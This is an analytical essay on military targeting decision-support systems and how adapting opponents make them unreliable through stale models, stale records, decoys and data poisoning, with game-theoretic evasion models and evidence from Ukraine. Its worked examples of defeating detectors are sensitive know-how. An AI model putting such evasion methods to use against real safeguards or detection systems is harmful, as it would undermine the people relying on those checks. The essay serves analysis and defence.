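# Military decision-support models and adversaries who adapt: stale training data, automation bias and the human in the loop

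## Decision-support models in war and three ways their information goes out of date

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options, leaving the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to find targets in imagery, rank threats, match weapons to targets and propose plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1970s, when engineers wrote intricate decision trees by hand and gradually added expert knowledge to them. Most newer systems instead learn from past examples, called training data. Developers collect these examples and fit a model's parameters to them, so the model reflects statistical patterns that nobody wrote down.

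A decision-support model trained on last year's battlefield works well as long as this year's looks similar, so an opponent who knows about the model has good reason to change how they fight. Adversarial adaptation is a deliberate change of behaviour by an opponent that makes a model less useful. In public debate, people tend to call the resulting mistakes "outdated AI" or "bad data", labels they also use for mistakes that have quite different causes and need different fixes.

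### From sensor to recommendation

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that, according to a senior Pentagon official, the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran. A second official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

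CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how users find and strike targets with the software. The system combines data from many feeds; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. Human analysts review and validate these labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm recommends and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, listing the time to strike, distance and fuel requirement for each. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same interface.

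The version of the software that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through its Scarlet Dragon exercises also sent each strike request up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as an Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets chosen and those dismissed.

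Large language models add a further layer. They learn from very large bodies of text and can answer questions in ordinary English. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the addition of Claude, Anthropic's model, to late 2024, after which commanders could generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS describes language models taking in thousands of computer-vision detections and finding patterns in them over time. Because those detections are themselves the output of a learned model, errors in them can carry over into the language model's analysis.

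The officer receives a compact product, such as the ranked target list in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' worked example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, and the officer can accept it, reject it or ask for new options. Much of the analysis happens before the officer sees this product. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes machines taking over a much larger share of sorting data, detecting anomalies and generating candidate explanations. A staff officer doing this work might once have noticed that an old assumption no longer held.

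Other armed forces have comparable tools. Israel's Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate and evaluate buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel's Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on data such as phone records, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. Wood and colleagues caution that most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Ukraine's Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared digital map. The three main cases in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) are Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

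### The person's place in the process

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts without anyone approving or supervising at the time. This matches the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which Wood and colleagues give as one that selects and engages targets without human input at the time.

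Palantir says its Maven software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, a Reuters report in Newsmax, 2026). The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this omission is a mistake because the software shapes the choice before the person makes it.

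Whether human approval works as a check depends partly on how people treat advice from machines. They may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that is good enough to follow, which is called algorithm aversion. Both are harder to avoid as a model ages, because the right amount of trust changes while the screen looks the same.

### Stale models, stale records and deceptive inputs

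A *stale model* is one whose training data no longer represent the inputs it receives. Suppose an army trains a detector on photographs of rocket launchers parked in open fields. The opponent notices that launchers in fields get hit and starts parking them in farm sheds, with only the front end showing. The army's drone camera works and its footage is genuine, but the detector misses most of the launchers because its training data contained no images of partly hidden ones.

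Suppose the detector examines 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a launcher. Before the launchers move into sheds, it flags 90 of those 100 scenes, a hit rate of 90 percent, and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The reviewing analyst receives 135 alerts, two-thirds of them correct. After the move, the detector flags only 40 of the scenes with launchers, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. The analyst now receives 85 alerts, and more than half of them (45) are false.

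Careful review can remove those 45 false alerts, but it can't find the 60 launchers that produced no alert, because there is no entry on the screen to question. The change also worsens calibration, which is the match between stated or felt confidence and how often one is right. If the software attached a confidence of 67 percent to these alerts, that figure was accurate before the change but is far too high afterwards, when only 47 percent are correct.

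This problem is generally called distribution shift, which is any difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the model receives in use. In one kind, concept drift, the same observation comes to mean something different, as when a closed shed stops indicating a farm and starts indicating a launcher. Distribution shift can happen without an enemy causing it. Probasco reports that during the development of Maven, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. The obvious way to fix a stale model is to retrain it. In the invented case, that would require enough confirmed pictures of launchers in sheds, and the opponent would have to keep leaving the front end in view.

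A *stale record* is an entry in a database, such as a target list, that was once true and no longer is. For example, a database may list a warehouse as an ammunition store although the army emptied it six years ago and a furniture maker moved in. An up-to-date image model correctly identifies the building as a warehouse, but the ranking software still places it high on the list because the database assigns it military value. Retraining the image model would not fix this; somebody has to check the entry against recent intelligence and correct it. This kind of error can occur without any learned model. The US intelligence maps that did not show a school at Minab, in Iran, before a US missile hit it in February 2026 may be an instance, though Klare regards the role of AI in that strike as unclear. Retraining can even make matters worse if developers take their labels from the faulty database,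 because photographs of the furniture workshop then enter the training data as examples of an ammunition store.

With a *deceptive input*, the opponent shows the sensor something false, such as an inflatable launcher with a small heater inside. The model can mistake this decoy for a real launcher even if the camera and thermal sensor record its shape and warmth correctly, the developers retrained the model last week, and the database has no errors. Retraining helps only if the decoy differs from a real launcher in something the sensor records and the developers have confirmed examples of decoys to train on. If the two look identical to the camera, more camera data won't help the model distinguish them, and the army needs a different sensor or another source of information.

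Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish spoofed sensor data, which mislead a system during operations, from data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data beforehand. Poisoning can look like staleness because in both cases the fault lies in what the model learned. Telling them apart matters for repair, because retraining on the same corrupted data would reproduce the fault.

Some incidents will fit more than one category. A new type of decoy, for example, is a deceptive input that also lies outside the training data. Asking what would have made the output right helps to classify an incident. If the answer is better training examples, the model was stale. If it is a corrected entry, the record was stale. If only a true view of the scene would have helped, the opponent deceived the sensor. When an incident has more than one answer, one repair may not be enough.

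### The knowledge cutoff of a language model

A language model's information starts to go out of date at its knowledge cutoff, the point after which its training data contain nothing new. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an effective cutoff as the latest date represented in the training data, and treats the model as encoding facts as they stood on that date. One of its examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat, has an effective cutoff of September 2022. When asked who holds a position that has changed hands since its cutoff, such a model may well name the earlier holder, and the answer will read as fluently as a correct one.

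Users do not always know when a model's training data ends. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, a test that estimates this date from a model's knowledge of recent events, partly because some developers do not declare one. More worryingly, they observe that a model may blend outdated facts with general knowledge while reasoning. An intelligence summary might then rely on an old command structure without mentioning it.

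A system can look up current information instead of being retrained, but it doesn't always do so. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the event, and ChatGPT flatly denied it had happened. Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for that version was September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer because the system searched the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the software was at fault for deciding inconsistently when to search, as nobody is likely to have retrained the model in two days. That seems right about the product, but the underlying model was presumably just as out of date both times, and the search results made up for it the second time.

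A stale record can also mislead a model that has more current knowledge. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes an experiment with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in which models answered with and without the accompanying passage. When the passage contained out-of-date facts, models often moved back towards the older answer, even though they may have held newer knowledge. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so it gives no error rate for military use. It is still relevant to Maven, which, according to CSIS, has a tool called Maven Threads that analyses documents users upload. Updating the language model would not by itself correct out-of-date information in those documents.

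### Whether the present setting resembles the training data

Commanders rarely have the time or access to inspect a model's parameters. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a short framework of questions for them about scope, data and how people and machines interact. The scope question is how well defined and understood the tasks are for which the system should and should not be used. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow scope, which makes it easier to test and harder to misuse.

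The paper's main concern here is a change of context. Models tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those they were trained on. Several models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The paper's military-relevant example is a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily perform well over Germany or Russia. Operators can sometimes see performance decline easily, but not always, so the paper calls for testing models under different operating conditions and passing the results on to users.

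A commander should also ask whether the system describes the present or predicts the future. Weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even with plentiful measurements and well-understood physics, and predictions of human decisions have neither. The same evidence can be presented as a prediction or as something closer to a description. "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" is a prediction, while a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with certain indicators is closer to a description. The second wording is also useful when data may be out of date, because it prompts the reader to ask whether those past cases still resemble the present one.

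Open-ended products make that comparison difficult. Probasco and colleagues criticise early demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. Without a defined set of tasks, nobody can say which tasks the developers have tested, or under what conditions. Even a well-tested system would leave some uncertainty. Tossing a fair coin more times improves the estimate of its odds but doesn't reveal the next result. Probasco and colleagues put predicting where an enemy will move in the same class, and compare it to guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors.

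Questions about the data include how people collected them, how often anyone updates them, and what irregularities they may contain. Adversaries differ in how well they avoid observation and practice deception, and they hide their most valuable equipment, so the data contain the fewest examples of the equipment commanders most want covered. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the same framework.

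The framework is a guide to judgement and provides no measurements. By its own account, it lacks exact information about the inner workings of the systems it surveys, so it cannot show how often a fielded system would fail its questions. It acknowledges that a satisfactory answer can go out of date. It recommends that commanders keep every deployment reversible, and that units using these systems undergo frequent, if not continuous, assessment because the environment around the software keeps changing.

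## Why accuracy falls when an opponent responds to the model

A detector learns how what a sensor records relates to what is really there. Call the observation x, for example the pixels that show one vehicle in a drone image, and call the truth y, either "launcher" or "other vehicle". The training data are a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of appearance and truth. It can be split in two ways:

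P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here x is a vehicle's appearance and y is whether it is a launcher. P(x) is how often each appearance occurs, and P(y) is how common launchers are. P(y | x) is the probability that a vehicle with a given appearance is a launcher, while P(x | y) is the distribution of appearances among launchers, or among other vehicles. A classifier in effect estimates P(y | x) and raises an alert when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Each of these quantities can change after training, and how much accuracy falls depends on which one changes.

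### Changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y | x)

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The best possible classifier is unchanged, but the fitted one may still be biased, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), because training minimised the average error over the old mix of inputs. Suppose a detector errs on 4% of daylight images and 30% of dusk images, and only 2% of its training images show dusk. Its average training error is 4.5%, to which the dusk mistakes contribute little. If the army then flies half its missions at dusk, the average error rises to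 17%.

*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. If a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% moves from a sector where 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers to one where 20 are, it finds 18 launchers and raises 49 false alerts. Only 27% of its alerts are now right, down from 67%, even though its hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed. This is the easiest case to repair. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust the model's probabilities with Bayes' theorem once the new proportions are known. In this example, the odds that an alert was right were 2 to 1 in the first sector. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher fell from 1:9 to 1:49, so the new odds that an alert is right are 2 × 9/49, or 18 to 49, which is equivalent to 27%.

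Concept drift, as with the farm sheds, is a change in P(y | x). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, calls this perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model estimates. The paper's strict definition also requires P(x) to stay fixed. Real changes seldom fit that definition, and *Shift Happens* has a residual group for cases in which both P(x | y) and P(y | x) change. It describes these as hard to adapt to because the link between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

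### What the opponent adds

Bad weather degrades images of every vehicle in the area, however well the detector recognises each one. An opponent, by contrast, can choose which vehicles to change and how, and will look for the change that does the most harm for the least effort. Even a small change to P(x, y), the joint distribution of images and their correct labels, can then sharply reduce accuracy, because it falls on the cases the detector handles worst.

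The change may also be a response to the model's own success. The better a detector is at finding launchers in open fields, the more reason the opponent has to move them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that ordinary methods for concept drift don't cover this case, because they let the process that generates the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. High accuracy last month is therefore weaker evidence of high accuracy next month than it would be for a weather model.

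Two simple measures can make a detector much less accurate, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers, and the detector starts with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The opponent then hides half of the launchers that the detector used to find, which cuts the hit rate to 45%. It also makes other vehicles resemble launchers, for example by fitting lorries with dummy tubes, which raises the false-alarm rate to 20%.

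| Opponent's action | Launchers found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| Hiding only | 45 | 45 | 50% | 55 |
| Lookalikes only | 90 | 180 | 33% | 10 |
| Both | 45 | 180 | 20% | 55 |

The analyst used to find two launchers in every three alerts and now finds one in every five. The lookalikes reduce the share of correct alerts more than the hiding does, because there are nine other vehicles for every launcher and even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate produces many false alerts. Hiding causes the detector to miss launchers. Overall accuracy, which counts both correct alerts and vehicles correctly ignored, falls from 94.5% to 76.5%, below the 90% that a detector would score if it never raised an alert.

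### Why the confidence scores need not fall

The software's confidence scores may not change while this happens. A score is calculated from x with parameters fixed in training. The calculation doesn't use the truth y, so a change in P(y | x) does not affect the score. Suppose an alert carries a confidence of 67% because two-thirds of such vehicles in the training data were launchers. A lorry with convincing dummy tubes also gets 67%, even though only 20% of alerts are now right. The average score could even rise if the dummies look more like textbook launchers than the real ones, which have mud and netting on them.

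The absence of an alert also becomes less reliable. Before the opponent adapts, 10 of the 865 vehicles without an alert are launchers, or about 1%. Afterwards, 55 of 775 are launchers, or about 7%.

Adjusting the scores can make them less accurate if the owner misjudges what has changed. The share of vehicles that trigger an alert has risen from 13.5% to 22.5%. An owner who assumes that the hit rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged will conclude that there are more launchers. Solving 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.225 gives p = 0.206, or 206 launchers when there are only 100. The Bayes correction for label shift then raises the confidence of each alert from 67% to 82%, while the true figure is 20%. More unlabelled images may not help. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a change in class proportions from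 covariate shift. The owner in this example needs vehicles whose identity somebody has confirmed by other means.

Experiments also give reason to doubt the scores. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data and found that traditional post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training, fell short. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still called for closer study of how such methods behave under natural shifts. Both papers concern shifts that nobody aimed at the model, which are probably milder than those an opponent causes deliberately.

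Scores sometimes fall, for instance when images become so dark that no class fits well. If an opponent disguises vehicles only enough to avoid an alert, their scores may cluster just below the alert threshold, so an unusual cluster there could also be a warning sign. An opponent who knows this can disguise the vehicles somewhat better.

### Games in which changing x has a price

How far the opponent will go depends on how much it loses by making each change. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, with spam filtering as the test case. Classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, with separate losses for missing spam and blocking legitimate messages. Adversary gains when a malicious message gets through, but loses W(x, x′) by changing the message from x to x′.

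The filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence for or against spam, adds up the evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Each change the spammer made to a message carried a penalty. The spammer looked for the changes with the smallest combined penalty that would bring the total under the threshold, and made them only if that penalty was less than the gain from getting through. Otherwise it sent the message unchanged. In one experiment, getting a message through was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add about 20 words per message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards.

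Dalvi and colleagues then gave the filter a model of the spammer. For each incoming message, it added up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a cost-minimising spammer would have disguised as that message. This filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as before the attack. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one with the spammer model missed 164.

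Those recoveries are probably close to a best case, because each player knew the other's costs, the filter knew how the spammer would reason, and the spammer assumed that the filter was unaware of it. When the game with added words ran for many rounds, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added innocent-looking words, and the filter learned to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped those words, and they began to look innocent again.

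The game differs from the launcher example because Adversary can alter only malicious messages. It therefore covers an opponent who hides real threats, but not one who makes harmless objects look like threats. In the test with added words, the filter that modelled the spammer blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked one or two. An army whose opponent can disguise lorries as launchers should not expect the same improvement in false alarms.

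Lowd and Meek argued in *Adversarial Learning* that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, but they also showed efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a simple linear classifier to evade it. In war, an opponent gets less clear feedback. After a strike on a launcher, the opponent knows that somebody found it, but may not know whether a detector, an informant or a radio intercept gave it away.

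Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a similar game in which the model's owner moves first. The owner, called Jury, publishes a classifier, and a second player, Contestant, sees it and may change x before Jury classifies it. Contestant receives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Turning a rejection into an acceptance therefore gains 2, and Contestant changes x only if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 2. Jury wants to classify the original x correctly. The paper's opening example is a school that uses the number of books at home to predict pupils' success. Books are cheap, so parents who know the rule can buy many and leave them unread.

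A model's owner can do better by expecting opponents to adapt. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people with a score of 50 or more are truly qualified. If candidates can raise their score by up to two points, a pass mark of 52 sorts them perfectly, because everyone who is qualified makes the effort to reach it. An army can likewise lower its alert threshold to catch launchers whose crews have disguised them slightly. But a farmer whose lorry looks a little like a launcher will not repaint it to stay below the new threshold, so the army will get more false alarms as well as find more launchers.

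The method also requires a good idea of the opponent's costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for one natural family of cost functions, in which each state is assigned a number and moving to a state with a higher number costs the difference. They also proved that, for general cost functions, even closely approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal classifier, one that small changes would not improve, is hard to find.

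The evidence is mixed on how much a wrong estimate of the opponent's costs reduces accuracy. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and with assumed costs that differed noticeably from the true ones. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, any error in the assumed cost can leave a classifier that looked perfect doing no better than chance. These results are compatible because the first comes from a single data set and the second describes a worst case. As a compromise, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) suggests choosing the classifier that does best against the worst cost function in a plausible range. That seems the more sensible starting point for an army, because its opponent has every reason to conceal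 what its disguises cost.

Keeping the model secret helps for a while, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider it a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer how a classifier works from its decisions.

### When using the model changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem more generally. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank rates a customer as high risk, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which people cause the change by adjusting their features.

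Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model with those parameters is in use. For the detector, D(θ) is the mix of vehicles, hiding places and disguises that the opponent presents to it. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ loss(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is an observation paired with the truth. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest PR(θ). A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any available model on the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

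Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, with β limiting how fast its slope can change. It must also be strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least γ. Finally, a change of one unit in the model's parameters θ may shift the resulting data distribution D(θ) by at most ε, and ε must be smaller than γ/β. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In a simulation with 18,357 credit records, where applicants could alter three of ten features, retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly.

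The paper gives a small example in which no model is stable, and it is easy to adapt to launchers. Suppose the model estimates the probability that the launchers are in sheds rather than fields. The opponent puts them all in sheds whenever that probability is below one half, and otherwise puts them all in fields. If the model predicts fields, the launchers will be in sheds. After retraining, it predicts sheds, and the opponent moves them back to the fields. This cycle continues indefinitely because each retraining fits the model to the launchers' previous location.

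An opponent who weighs costs against benefits can be expected to make sudden switches of this kind. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) points out that people will manipulate their features if the cost is slightly below the benefit but not if it is slightly above, so a small change in the classifier can cause a large jump in behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) obtains stability without assuming smooth reactions, by using learning methods that keep regret (the shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) low.

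A model can be stable and still be useless. Suppose the opponent spreads its launchers evenly between sheds and fields whenever the model treats the two alike. A model that always predicts "50%" then matches the actual frequencies, and retraining won't change it, but it doesn't help the analyst decide where to look. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that a model can be stable and perfectly calibrated on the data its predictions bring about while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

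Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model lies close to the optimum when deploying a model changes the data only slightly and the loss is well behaved. This guarantee no longer holds when the data change more, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The model's owner would have trouble noticing, because data gathered under one model generally don't show how another would perform in use, as *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview of the field, points out.

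The framework also assumes that D(θ) stays fixed, so that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. An army that has learned new tactics in the meantime breaks this assumption. Even a stable model may then need replacing, and useful data may be scarce. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study of cybersecurity data for the US Air Force, notes that where only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on, which limits performance.

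### What adaptation costs the opponent

Accuracy need not fall to zero, because in both games the opponent leaves x unchanged when changing it would lose more than it gains. As Dalvi and colleagues put it, a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Likewise, a launcher has to be able to fire. Its crew can easily cover it with netting, but they can't easily make it shorter or lighter, and at some point they have to bring it into the open.

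The detector's owner can therefore build it on features that are hard for the opponent to change. Hardt and colleagues treated the number of words in a spam post as easy to change and the web link as hard to change, since the post may exist to spread the link. But features that are hard to change may also take a lot of resources to measure. Dalvi and colleagues included a penalty for measuring each feature, though they didn't use it in their spam tests because reading an email takes almost no effort. They noted that in counter-terrorism, measurement can take large numbers of people and expensive equipment.

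Sometimes the owner can make it harder for the opponent to change the features the model uses. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* shows that a system with some control over this difficulty can predict better than one that takes it as given. An army might, for example, add a radar that detects metal under netting, so that the opponent has to find a garage instead.

When hiding takes effort, it may even help the model's owner more than the detections it prevents would have. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) counts the effort that a classifier imposes on the people who adapt to it, and treats it as a burden to keep low. In war, the owner wants the opponent to bear that burden. Suppose each of the 100 launchers fired four rockets a day, and the 45 newly hidden ones now fire only two because their crews must drive out and back. The opponent fires 90 fewer rockets a day,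 out of 400, without losing a launcher. If the 45 had stayed in the open, the owner would have had to destroy 23 of them to reduce the fire by more than that. If the owner could realistically have hit only ten, the detector does more good by driving launchers into hiding than it would have done by finding them, even though its measured hit rate has halved.

This argument depends on numbers that are missing from the theory, above all how much fighting power the opponent loses by hiding. Opponents in war will also give up a lot to avoid detection, because a launcher crew that fails to adapt may be killed, whereas a spammer only loses a sale. A more effective detector makes even burdensome concealment worthwhile. Lookalikes may require few resources from the opponent, in which case most of the burden falls on the side that has to check them or fires at them. Some of it can also fall on civilians.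 If the opponent disguises launchers as farm lorries and the model's owner responds by lowering the alert threshold, the additional false alarms will include real farm lorries driven by civilians.

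## Camouflage, decoys and changed habits on the battlefield

Both armies in Ukraine hide equipment, set out decoys and use many drones to search for targets. The war probably provides the best available evidence on how well target-recognition software works against an opponent who adapts, but little of it consists of measurements. The fullest account, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell.

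An opponent can change a model's input data by hiding equipment, setting out decoys or altering its own routines. It can also try to tamper with the model's training data.

### Concealment

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. Matviyuk has a commercial interest in the subject, and although the claim doesn't flatter his product, it supports his company's practice of leaving the final strike decision to an operator. His figure is an estimate rather than a measured hit rate, since he gave no number of trials and didn't say whether the software overlooked the other targets or noticed them and failed to lock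 on.

CSIS is more favourable about recognition software on board drones. It reports that the distance at which the software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The paper's summary says the software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but a later passage lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition and reports that they confuse both algorithms and human operators. The later passage seems closer to current practice, because CSIS also says the software in use is limited, for now, to basic recognition and tracking.

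Matviyuk and CSIS may both be right, because range and hit rate measure different things. A drone that recognises an exposed tank from a kilometre away may still miss one under a net. Some of the range figures also come from the makers. The company ZIR System offers software that locks on to targets from 1 kilometre, but CSIS gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for it.

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This software steers the drone through its final approach, usually after an operator has confirmed the target, so the figure doesn't measure recognition accuracy and leaves out targets that nobody found. If an army's drones find 45 of 100 hidden vehicles and strike each of those once with a 75% success rate, they hit about 34 of the 100.

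Testing a model on the same kinds of vehicle with and without camouflage would give a better measure. Ukraine's Avengers team, which develops recognition models for the Delta system, has suitable test images. They are separate from its training data and include tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. CSIS describes these images but reports no scores for models tested on them.

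Some of the changes in those images have little to do with fooling software. Crews put up nets to stop drones from reaching a vehicle, but the nets also change how the vehicle looks. Battle damage can change its appearance too. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, mentions that Maven's algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

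Concealment that works on people doesn't always work on a model. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes an early trial in Somalia in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. The software had previously analysed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered and analysts soon stopped using it. The detection helped to win over sceptics. But it is a single success, with no count of the people the algorithm missed, and the person was presumably hiding from human eyes rather than from an algorithm.

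### Decoys

Ukrainian and Russian forces both use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to CSIS. A good decoy can fool the analyst as well as the model, so human review protects less against decoys than against mistakes that only a machine would make. CSIS does not estimate how often recognition software reports a decoy as a real target.

Decoys also take up reviewers' time. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, notes that a large number of false alerts could overwhelm the people who check them, until they have to ignore the system. It adds that decoys can also help the model's owner, because each exposed decoy becomes a training example, while a well-hidden launcher produces no alert to learn from.

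A second kind of sensor can help tell decoys from real equipment. Skydio, an American manufacturer that has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, told CSIS that its newer model carries a thermal camera that lets operators judge whether a vehicle was recently active. Such a camera could distinguish an unheated dummy from a tank with a warm engine. It would be less useful at dawn, when a real tank parked all night may also be cold.

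### Changed routines

When Russia invaded in 2022, large numbers of its vehicles moved along Ukraine's main roads. The volunteers who later became the Avengers team collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, labelled it and trained models to recognise the vehicles. Then Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, and in most areas their equipment no longer moved freely. CSIS reports that the camera footage, and the models trained on it, became less useful. The models may have still recognised tanks on roads just as accurately, but few tanks remained on those roads. The team turned to drone footage, which showed vehicles from new angles and at different sizes and resolutions.

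A change of routine can make a model outdated even if the opponent has never heard of the model. Russia, for example, presumably didn't retreat to escape the cameras. It is therefore hard to tell from the outside whether an opponent has adapted to the software or to the war in general.

American staff had a similar problem with Maven. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks at the start of the invasion. The staff gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight on images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The column was a convenient source of training images because it stood in plain view, but an army that has learned to disperse and hide its vehicles won't provide many such images.

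Ukraine's air defence offers a clearer case of deliberate change. Radar emissions might attract Russian attacks, so Ukrainian crews keep many radars switched off by default. A network of microphones called Zvook listens for drones and missiles, and crews turn on a radar mainly when the microphones raise an alert. This leaves fewer signals for Russian equipment to detect. Like many adaptations, it involves a sacrifice, because a radar cannot detect anything while it is off.

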